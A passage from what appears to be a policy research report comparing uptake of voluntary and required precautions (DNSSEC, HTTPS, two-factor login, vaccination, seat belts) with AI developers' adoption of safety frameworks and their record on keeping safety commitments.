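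Cost may also explain part of the difference. Cutting emissions meant redesigning engines and persuading customers to buy smaller or more efficient cars, which is much harder than adding a sensor and some software. Individual targets therefore might not have been enough for the European firms to meet their pledge. Their failure still shows that a small group of firms under a serious regulatory threat can all sign up and fall short.

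A voluntary programme for American investment banks failed more completely. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest ones assess their own risks, and all five eligible banks joined. The oil spill commission recounts that the agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated their exposure to a fall in house prices. The banks had even more reason than the utilities to fear one another's failure, but they had no equivalent of INPO's inspectors, who came from rival companies and knew what to look for.

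## How much does uptake rise when a precaution becomes cheap, automatic or required?

Nuclear operators and carmakers faced several kinds of pressure at once, so their records don't show how much each kind contributed. Comparing uptake of the same precaution with and without a discount, a default or a rule gives a better idea of each one's effect.

### Discounts for signed domains

Registrars, the companies that sell domain names, pay a yearly fee for each name to the registry that runs the domain ending, such as .nl. The Dutch registry, SIDN, began signing with DNSSEC in 2010 and started charging registrars less for signed domains in 2012. Over 36% of .nl domains were signed by December 2014 (Internet Society, 2014), and the share was 46% in SIDN's *DNSSEC Inventory, February 2017* (2017). Sweden and Norway also offered discounts.

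Endings without a discount stayed far behind. In figures that van Rijswijk-Deij, Le and colleagues (2018) presented in *DNSSEC Operational Practices*, 58% of Norwegian and 54% of Swedish domains were signed, compared with 3% in Iceland, 2% in Denmark and 1% in Finland. They also compared large and small operators, the companies that run the servers for domains, in July 2017:

| Domain ending | Discount | Signed, large operators | Signed, small operators |
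|---|---|---|---|
| .nl | Yes | 63% | 8.5% |
| .se | Yes | 63% | 4.8% |
| .com | No | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The discount was only a few per cent of the fee. At 10 cents per domain, a company with 500,000 domains would save €50,000 a year, which could pay for the work of signing them, while a company with 200 domains would save €20. Large operators therefore had a reason to sign, and 14 of them were responsible for over 80% of the signed .nl domains.

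Small operators had almost nothing to gain, yet they signed several times as many of their .nl and .se domains as of their .com domains, so something besides money probably helped. SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion* mentions support for the necessary software. Norway's registry paid for training and let registrars sign domains without asking their holders. These measures may also explain part of the rise among large operators, though the *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) concluded that price was the main driver.

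Norway's 10% discount lasted about two years, with a final bonus in December 2017. Registrars signed a large share of domains within months, and that share held after the payments ended. A temporary subsidy can be enough when most of a precaution's cost is in setting it up.

The Dutch discount had little further effect once the large registrars had signed their domains. SIDN's *Majority of Dutch domains and internet users have DNSSEC security* reports growth of only 1 or 2 percentage points a year in the four years to December 2022. A subsidy that grows with an AI developer's size would probably have the same weakness, because it would be worth least to the small developers whose uptake is most in doubt.

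### How HTTPS stalled and then spread

HTTPS stops anyone between a browser and a website from reading or altering the traffic. It dates from the mid-1990s, but most sites other than online shops didn't use it. Their owners would have had to buy a certificate, install it and keep renewing it, mainly for their visitors' benefit.

HTTPS took more than 20 years to reach about half of web traffic, a level it hit in February 2017 according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. By the end of that year the average was 66% (EFF, 2017), so uptake rose about a third as much in ten months as it had in the previous two decades. Google has since reported that the share of pages loaded over HTTPS in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off.

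Two changes came just before or during the rapid growth. In late 2015 a non-profit, Let's Encrypt, began giving out free certificates, along with software to install and renew them automatically. Browser makers then started warning users about sites that had no encryption. From January 2017 Chrome put the words "Not secure" beside unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to every unencrypted page.

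The warnings would have been much less useful ten years earlier, because nearly every page would have carried one. People would have learned to ignore them, and site owners would have had little to fear. Early adopters made it possible to put stronger pressure on the remaining sites. This resembles the threshold models, except that the late adopters were responding to a few browser makers as well as to other sites.

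It is hard to tell how much of the growth came from free certificates and how much from the warnings. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, tracked progress up to 2017 and describes a long campaign that also included outreach and better tools for developers. Google had also begun to rank encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results in 2014. The White House required federal agencies to use HTTPS. Afterwards, the share of executive branch sites using it rose from a clear minority to a clear majority and overtook the private sector's, according to 18F (2017), a technology office within the US government.

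Popular sites also adopted HTTPS first, so the encrypted share of page visits rose faster than the share of sites supporting HTTPS. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) noted that most visits were already encrypted when only a minority of sites supported it.

The growth of HTTPS is a good reason not to treat a low early adoption rate as final. But a browser can check for encryption on every visit and show the visitor the result immediately. Customers have no comparable way to see whether a developer tested its AI model for dangerous abilities, so someone would have to check this before a warning label could be applied.

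### Switching a precaution on by default

In early 2018, when users had to turn on two-step login themselves, fewer than 10% of active Google accounts had it. In 2021, Google began turning it on for users. It aimed to add 150 million users by the end of that year (*Making sign-in safer and more convenient*) and later reported that it had enrolled over 150 million people (Kim 2022, *Making you safer with 2SV*).

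This doesn't give an adoption rate, because Google didn't say how many accounts were active or how many people later turned the feature off. The company has well over a billion users, so the change would have added at most about 15 percentage points to uptake.

Kim also reported a 50% decrease in compromised accounts among the people enrolled. 9to5Google quotes the company as comparing them with accounts "not enrolled", although Kim's figure sounds like a comparison with the same accounts a year earlier. If the comparison was with accounts not enrolled, part of the difference may have existed already, because accounts that were easy to enrol, such as those with a phone number on file, may have belonged to people who took more care.

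Even a true halving would be a much smaller benefit than volunteers appear to get. Microsoft's figures imply that business accounts with multi-factor login were over 100 times less likely to be compromised than those without it. The two companies have different users and may count compromises differently, but self-selection probably accounts for part of the gap.

A default can also raise uptake immediately. KPN, a Dutch internet provider, switched on DNSSEC checking for all its broadband and mobile customers, who didn't have to do anything. SIDN estimated that this gave the protection to 30% or 40% of the country's internet users.

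### Requirements from GitHub, Google and Yahoo

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code. A thief who takes over a programmer's account can slip malicious code into software that millions of other people use, so strangers get much of the benefit of a secure login.

In May 2022, GitHub announced that everyone who contributed code would need two-factor login by the end of 2023 (*Software security starts with the developer*). About 16.5% of active users had it at the time. GitHub introduced the rule in stages from March 2023. By April 2024, nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 had enrolled, according to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024).

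The two rates describe different groups. GitHub first required two-factor login from contributors chosen partly for how much damage their accounts could do if stolen, and they may have been more likely to use it already. Across all active contributors, including many the rule didn't yet cover, adoption rose by 54%. If their adoption also started at 16.5%, it would have reached only about 25%. The 95% is the better guide to how a requirement affects the people it covers, while the 54% rise is the better guide to how a partial requirement affects the whole site.

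GitHub also made compliance easier by redesigning the enrolment process, adding new login methods and prompting users after 28 days to check that their setup worked. Requests for help with two-factor login fell by a third even as more people used it. Easier compliance, as well as the requirement itself, may therefore explain some of the 95% uptake.

Google and Yahoo used their position in email in a similar way. Anyone can put another organisation's domain in the "From" line of a message. Under a standard called DMARC, the domain's owner publishes a record of how it wants receiving servers to handle messages that fail an authenticity check. The owner can ask them to take no action, treat the messages as suspicious or reject them.

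In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would need a DMARC record from February 2024, as dmarcian's *The Rise of DMARC Adoption* recounts. Google defined a bulk sender as roughly anyone who sent 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. A sender that ignored the rule risked having its mail refused.

The response was quick. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* counted 2.5 million domains that newly set up DMARC or another form of email authentication in the first 60 days of 2024. More than half a million of them were among the top ten million domains, so at least 5% of that group added a form of authentication within two months. Valimail sells email authentication, but it also relays Google's figure of a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users.

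Google also found that 50% more bulk senders were following good security practices. This is a relative increase, so uptake could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The fall in unauthenticated messages doesn't give an adoption rate either, because some senders may have stopped emailing Gmail users instead of complying.

### When an employer or a state requires it

Influenza vaccination protects health workers and their patients. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention surveys these workers each year about whether they were vaccinated and whether their employer required or recommended it. *Influenza and COVID-19 Vaccination Coverage Among Health Care Personnel* (Meghani, Garacci and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2024–25 season, 97.3% of workers whose employer required the vaccine had received it, compared with 73.9% where the employer only recommended it and 42.6%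 where the employer did neither.

An earlier round of the survey separates convenience from compulsion. Black, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Influenza Vaccination Coverage Among Health Care Personnel*, found these rates for 2017–18:

| What the employer did | Vaccinated |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.6% |
| Offered free vaccination at work on one day | 70.4% |
| Offered free vaccination at work on several days | 76.0% |
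| Required vaccination | 94.8% |

Where employers made the vaccine free and easy to get, uptake was roughly halfway between its level where they did nothing and its level where they required it.

These figures compare different workplaces in the same year, so they may overstate the effect of a new requirement. Hospitals are more likely than nursing homes to require the vaccine, and their staff may be more willing to get it anyway. But the gap is just as clear within long-term care, where 89.3% of workers with a requirement were vaccinated, compared with 42.4% of those whose employer did nothing. Workers who object to vaccines may also avoid employers that require them. The survey relies on volunteers from online panels, who reported their own vaccination status.

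US states passed seat-belt laws at different times, which allows a real before-and-after comparison. Belts mainly protect the wearer, so they aren't fully a costly precaution, but they show how much uptake depends on enforcement. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) gives each state's rate of use before its law and immediately afterwards. The average rose from 31% to 48%. In New York, which passed the first law in 1984, use rose from 16% to 52%, while in Maine and South Dakota it didn't change.

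After controlling for national trends and lasting differences between states, Cohen and Einav found that seat belt laws with secondary enforcement raised belt use by about 11 percentage points. Under these laws, police may fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offence. Laws with primary enforcement, which let police stop a car for a seat belt violation alone, raised use by about 22 points. The size of the fine made no measurable difference. In four states that repealed their laws and later reinstated them, belt use dropped sharply after repeal and rose again immediately after reinstatement.

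Influences other than laws have also raised seat belt use since 1984. National use had reached 91.3% by 2025, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). New Hampshire, which has never required adults to wear belts, was lower, at 78.2% in the National Safety Council (NSC)'s latest figures, but that is still far above the 31% that other states averaged before their laws. However, the habit may have spread to New Hampshire partly from states that had laws.

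But new habits don't spread to everyone. On the San Carlos Apache reservation in Arizona, seat belt use stayed below 20% from 2004 to 2010, when most Americans already wore seat belts. *Reducing Motor Vehicle-Related Injuries at an Arizona Indian Reservation* reports that use rose from 19% in 2011 to 47% in 2013, after the tribe introduced a law with primary enforcement.

### Which kinds of pressure raised uptake most?

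The table puts the cases in rough order of pressure. Gains are in percentage points.

| Pressure | Precaution and comparison | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | DNSSEC signing, .com against .nl and .se, 2017 | 0.8% | 51–52% | About 51 |
| Discount, small operators only | The same | 1.0% | 5–9% | 4–8 |
| Free and convenient | Flu vaccination, 2017–18 | 48% | 70–76% | 23–28 |
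| Free certificates and browser warnings | HTTPS page loads in Chrome, 2015 to about 2020 | 30–45% | 95–99% | At least 50 |
| Default | Google two-step login, 2018 to 2022 | Under 10% | Unknown | At most about 15 |
| Platform's requirement | GitHub two-factor login, 2022 to 2024 | 16.5% of active users | 95% of those required | About 78 |
| Employer's requirement | Flu vaccination, 2024–25 | 43% | 97% | 55 |
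| State law | Seat belts, just before and after each law | 31% | 48% | 17 (11 or 22 after adjustment) |

Stronger pressure doesn't always raise uptake more. A discount of a few cents raised DNSSEC adoption more than the threat of a fine raised seat belt use. Only a few companies had to respond to the discount, because each could sign hundreds of thousands of domains, while a seat belt law has to change what millions of drivers do on every trip.

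Enforcement also matters more than whether the rule is a law. GitHub can identify and restrict accounts that lack two-factor login, and a hospital can ask each employee for proof of vaccination, but police see only a small fraction of unbelted drivers. These cases suggest that requiring a precaution that each small AI developer must take for itself could bring uptake above 90% if whoever set the requirement could check compliance and refuse service to developers who didn't comply. Without such checks, the gain might be closer to the 11 to 22 points from seat belt laws.

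### Doing the minimum

People who adopt a precaution because of a reward or a rule often do only what the reward or rule requires. The Google and Yahoo rules for bulk senders accepted a DMARC record with the weakest setting, a request that receiving servers take no action against forged messages. Domain owners can use this setting to find faults before they block any mail, but many seem to go no further. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) checked 129 organisations in March 2026 and found that 71% had a DMARC record, but only 40% had one with a stronger setting. Many of these organisations are probably not bulk senders, so we can't tell from these figures how much the rules contributed to the use of the weak setting.

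The US government demanded more of its own agencies, directing them in 2017 to progress to the strictest setting, under which servers reject forged messages. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that DMARC adoption among the agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months. Evidently, uptake can be high even under a strict standard when the body that sets it has authority over everyone it covers.

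The DNSSEC discounts also led some operators to sign domains without following good security practice. Operators should replace their signing keys regularly, because an attacker has longer to break or steal an old key. Replacing them is complicated, and the discount didn't depend on it. Van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues found that large operators followed the recommended schedule for only 8% of their signed .nl domains, compared with 39% for small operators, which had little money at stake and presumably signed for security. Most of the domains that missed the schedule kept the same key throughout the study, which lasted almost 18 months in the Netherlands.

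Some of the same large operators also signed domains under .com, .net and .org, where they earned no discount. They left about half of those domains only partly set up, so the signatures gave no protection.

A requirement can also go largely unenforced. In the 2023–24 season, only 55.6% of health workers who said their employer required the current COVID-19 vaccine had received it, rising to 82.8% a year later. Both estimates are uncertain because few employers had such a rule, but they are well below the 97% for influenza.

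SIDN eventually tightened its terms and now pays the discount only for domains signed with secure, modern algorithms, according to SIDN Labs' *DNSSEC metrics*. A rule requiring AI developers to publish a safety framework would invite the same minimal compliance unless it also specified what the framework had to contain and someone checked whether developers followed it.

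## How many AI developers have adopted voluntary safety frameworks?

Some AI developers are now legally required to publish a safety framework, but the practice began before any law required it. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had promised to publish one under the Seoul commitments (60%) had done so. The rate falls to about a third if the total also includes Chinese companies that made similar promises at home.

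### What a safety framework contains

Most safety frameworks start with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would create a severe risk. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

The developer tests its models to see whether they are close to a threshold. It promises that if one is, it will protect the model's weights better against theft and put stronger safeguards on its use. OpenAI's framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development.

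METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 published frameworks. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and it proposed the idea of such policies in 2023. It looked for nine elements:

| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks with it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Which abilities would call for new protections | 9 of 12 |
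| Full elicitation | How tests will avoid underestimating the model | 7 |
| Test schedule | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Weight security | How it will protect the weights from theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | How it will prevent misuse of the model | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
| Halting development | When it will stop building the model | 8 |
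| Accountability | Who will oversee the policy | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the policy | 12 |

Only six of the 12 frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi. The framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, contains four. All 12 companies promise some form of oversight, but a third set no conditions for halting development. Committing to such conditions is potentially the most expensive of the nine elements.

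The frameworks also cover different dangers. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Cohere's framework covers more ordinary harms, such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. A count of frameworks therefore includes some that barely address catastrophic risk.

### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the Seoul summit in May 2024. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed the pledge later.

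By December 2025, nine more signatories had published safety frameworks: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic (an American start-up that builds coding models), Meta, Microsoft, Naver (a South Korean internet company), Nvidia and xAI. This raised the total from 3 to 12 in 19 months. The commitments probably helped, since they gave companies a deadline and a public list on which any absence would be noticeable. But some of the nine might have published anyway, because lawmakers in Europe and California were working on binding rules at the time.

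The other eight signatories appear in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a public index. Six had published nothing that METR counted:

- 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI, from China
- Mistral AI, from France
- Inflection AI, from the United States
- the Technology Innovation Institute, from Abu Dhabi

IBM had summarised its existing practices for governing AI, but the summary did not include a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR left both documents out of its count of 12. Including both would raise the rate to 14 of 20, or 70%.

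In 2026, companies that already had frameworks kept revising them. METR lists five new versions of Anthropic's policy, from 3.0 in February to 3.4. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a campaign group's assessment of AI companies, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as US and European legal deadlines approached. All five were already among the 12 publishers, so their new versions did not add to the total.

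### Chinese developers and their own commitments

Several of the best-known Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed the Seoul commitments. But in December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, these closely resembled the Seoul commitments.

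A second round followed in the summer of 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The new text put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing severe risks. DeepSeek did not sign it. A company can therefore drop out of a voluntary commitment within months by not signing the next version.

None of the 17 companies that signed commitments in China was among the 12 that METR listed in December 2025 as having published a safety framework. Of the companies that signed in Seoul, none of the three Chinese ones had published a framework, compared with 12 of the 17 from other countries. Three companies are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result for the 17 that signed in China is consistent with theirs.

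METR's total covers only companies, so it leaves out the framework that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed Chinese research institute, published in 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI. The lab then used the framework to assess Chinese and foreign models.

Chinese developers also have legal duties that many Western ones lack. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) mentions binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents, as well as voluntary national standards for managing risk. It concludes that these rules give Chinese companies stronger basic accountability on some measures. The lack of a framework is therefore weaker evidence about a company's safety work as a whole than about that one precaution.

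### Which developers now have to publish

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, such as additions and multiplications. A developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework if it also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. A start-up with little revenue has lighter duties, even if its model is just as large.

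The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at a tenth of the Californian figure. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Providers of such models must assess and reduce that risk, whatever their revenue. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 (Werner, 2026, *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce*), but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

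New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law. This is consistent with the idea that a voluntary code can prepare the way for a law, and also with the idea that companies will accept a law that requires little more than they already do.

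A framework that one of these laws requires no longer counts as voluntary, even if the company would have published it anyway. Under Californian law, a start-up below the revenue threshold that published the same document in 2026 would still be doing so voluntarily.

METR's December 2025 total is therefore nearly the last that measures voluntary publication. Even then, the European duties had applied for four months and California had passed SB 53, so companies knew that publication would be required. If a 2027 count found that 18 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, legal requirements might explain much of the increase.

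### Who signed the European Code of Practice

The AI Act's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it covers duties that the Act makes mandatory. The European Commission describes the code's chapter on safety and security as a way for providers of the most advanced models to comply with the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government objected that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign.

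About 26 companies had signed the EU Commission's AI code by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* reported 29 signatories by early 2026. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and said it would meet the EU AI Act's transparency and copyright rules by other means.

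Meta declined to sign. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The 29 signatures are not comparable with the 12 frameworks, because a company without a model that poses systemic risk can sign the Code and have nothing to do under its safety chapter. That chapter concerns only models with systemic risk, and the Code also has chapters on transparency and copyright.

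### New pledges in late 2026

Three more sets of promises appeared between September and December 2026. Each attracted a different group of companies.

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that they agreed to set up:

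1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither signed. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) recounts press reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had proposed the accord and circulated a draft. Zuckerberg called it one that "the whole industry could come to". The terms were undemanding, with no penalties or dates. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump opposed.

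The deadlines came in December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

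These deadlines make the accord easier to check than most AI pledges, because outsiders can ask each company on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor. As of early December, though, the companies had only made pledges. The accord also didn't increase the number of developers with safety frameworks, since all six signatories had already published one.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France hosted on 9 November, brought in new companies. Developers that signed promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to have a way of shutting a model down, even during training. They also promised to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

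Official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the statement was open to new endorsements, which explains the extra governments but not the missing company.

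Five of the ten companies on the Canadian list had not signed in Seoul: Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Smaller developers will evidently sign a general declaration, but this one required little of them. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration contained no shared limits on risk, and that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign it.

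No adoption rate can be calculated for the Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December, because the ten principles have no list of signatories, as Faisal (2026) notes in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*. King Charles had gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, led further private talks. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among those whose staff took part. Without a list of signatories, however, nobody can tell which companies are bound by the principles or have broken them.

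The table shows how ten prominent developers responded to the commitments that do have signatories:

| Developer | Signed in Seoul | Framework by December 2025 | EU Code | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
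| xAI | Yes | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | No |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the accord and the Paris Call. Not signing one of them is weak evidence that a company opposes safeguards, since politics also affects these choices. For instance, the accord was between American companies and their president, so a French or Chinese developer had no obvious way to join.

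### Signing again before keeping the last promise

Mistral signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 but had not published a safety framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. In the meantime it signed the European Code, and in November 2026 it signed the Paris Call. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits the Seoul commitments with helping to lay its groundwork.

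Mistral may have published a framework in 2026, or written one for European regulators without making it public. But by December 2025, it had missed the deadline for one pledge and still joined the next. IBM also signed the European Code while METR still regarded IBM's Seoul promise as unmet.

If organisers of new pledges don't ask whether companies kept their old ones, a company can get credit each time it signs. Adding up signatures across pledges would then overstate how many companies are taking precautions. Organisers could easily remedy this by publishing each signatory's record on earlier promises beside its name.

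### What share of developers have a framework?

The answer depends on both the standard for a framework and the choice of denominator. These rates are for December 2025:

| What counts as adoption | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A framework that METR counted | 20 Seoul signatories | 12, or 60% |
| The same, plus the IBM and Samsung documents | 20 Seoul signatories | 14, or 70% |
| A framework with all nine elements | 20 Seoul signatories | 6, or 30% |
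| A framework that METR counted | 34–37 signatories of the Seoul or first Chinese commitments | 12, or 32–35% |

The last denominator is a range because up to three Chinese companies may have signed both texts.

All of these rates leave out developers that made no promise. A better denominator for judging risk would be every developer that has trained a model using more than a set amount of computation, such as the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Many developers don't disclose how much computation they use, so any such count relies on estimates. Some of the 12 developers that published frameworks may also fall below the threshold.

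Assuming that all 12 publishers are above the line still gives an upper limit on uptake. The limit would be 60% if 20 developers had crossed the line in total, 40% if 30 had, and 30% if 40 had. Each publisher below the line would lower these figures.

Small developers probably adopt frameworks at a lower rate than any of these. If organisations that adapt another company's model count as developers, there are certainly more than 1,200 developers, and the 12 that have published frameworks would be less than 1% of them. Most have little reason to write a framework, because they do not build models that could approach the thresholds.

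Measured by use, coverage is much higher than any of these rates. The companies that have published frameworks include all three leading labs, as well as Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, so most use of the most capable American models involves a company with a framework. The largest gap in coverage is among Chinese developers, several of which release open-weight models that anyone can run without the developer's safeguards.

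## Do AI developers that make safety commitments carry them out and keep them?

By the end of 2024, companies that signed safety commitments with the White House had publicly shown that they had met about half of them. In 2026, expert reviewers found that at least four companies, including all three leading labs, had weakened their promises to stop work on a model that becomes too dangerous.

### Scoring the White House commitments

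In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The White House set no penalties and had no system for monitoring progress.

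Wang and colleagues took each of their 30 yes-or-no items from a phrase in the original text. They scored the 16 companies only on what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not on press reports or leaks.

Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. Two people who awarded points at random to 53% of the combinations would agree about half the time, so the researchers' agreement was only about 25 percentage points above chance.

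The researchers blame much of the disagreement on vague wording. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without saying what that involved. Meta was awarded the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### Which promises could companies show they had kept?

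Around the average of 53%, companies' scores ranged from 83.3% for OpenAI to 13.3% for Apple, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores for the eight commitments varied almost as widely. These averages come from the item scores in the Wang and colleagues paper's longer version:

| Commitment | Items | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated images and audio | 4 | 92% |
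| Reporting publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Testing models by trying to make them misbehave | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

The score for labelling is inflated because the researchers gave full marks to the half of the companies that had no models that produce images or audio. The other eight averaged about 84%, which is still the highest for any commitment.

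Palantir also got full marks for protecting weights, because the researchers did not consider it a developer of the most advanced models. Half of its 14 points came from items that didn't apply to it. Leaving out all such items lowers the overall average from 53% to about 50%.

Palantir's free points probably also explain why the study gives two average scores for weight protection. The version published at the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) gives 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The 16 companies received 11 of the 48 available points (22.9%), or 8 (17%) without Palantir's three. The lower figure better reflects what companies had disclosed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft did best, with two of the three points each.

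Companies were most likely to satisfy items that also helped them commercially. All 16 described what their models could do, which is good marketing, but only five published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard. Only OpenAI and Anthropic tested for every type of risk named in the commitments.

### Early signatories and large developers

Six of the companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers founded in July 2023. They averaged 74.4%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%. Membership earned points on two items, because the researchers counted the Forum as a way of sharing information about risks. Without those items, the gap shrinks only from 34 percentage points to about 30.

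The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%, but this largely reflects the same gap between the Forum's members and other companies, because six of the seven July signatories were members. The seventh, the start-up Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average. This is weak evidence, from one company, that a developer's resources may matter more than how early it signed. The non-members' average of 40.7% is therefore a better starting point than the overall average of 53% for developers outside the largest companies, although the ten non-members also included very large companies such as Apple and IBM.

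### What a low score means

Companies scored zero for work they did not disclose, but only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven without telling anyone. Wang and colleagues reply that it is fair to judge the companies by what they disclose, because they made their promises in public and have expressed support for transparency. They add that for each item on weight protection, at least one company disclosed enough to satisfy it, so the others could probably reveal more without helping anyone steal the weights.

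That reply is more convincing for some commitments than for others. A company has good reason to hide how it protects its weights, so the 17% figure may greatly understate the protection in place. But a reward for reporting flaws is useless if outsiders don't know about it, so the 34% average for that commitment is much stronger evidence that companies had not done what they promised.

Scores can also be too high. The researchers couldn't inspect anything inside the companies, so a company that exaggerated its work could have gained points.

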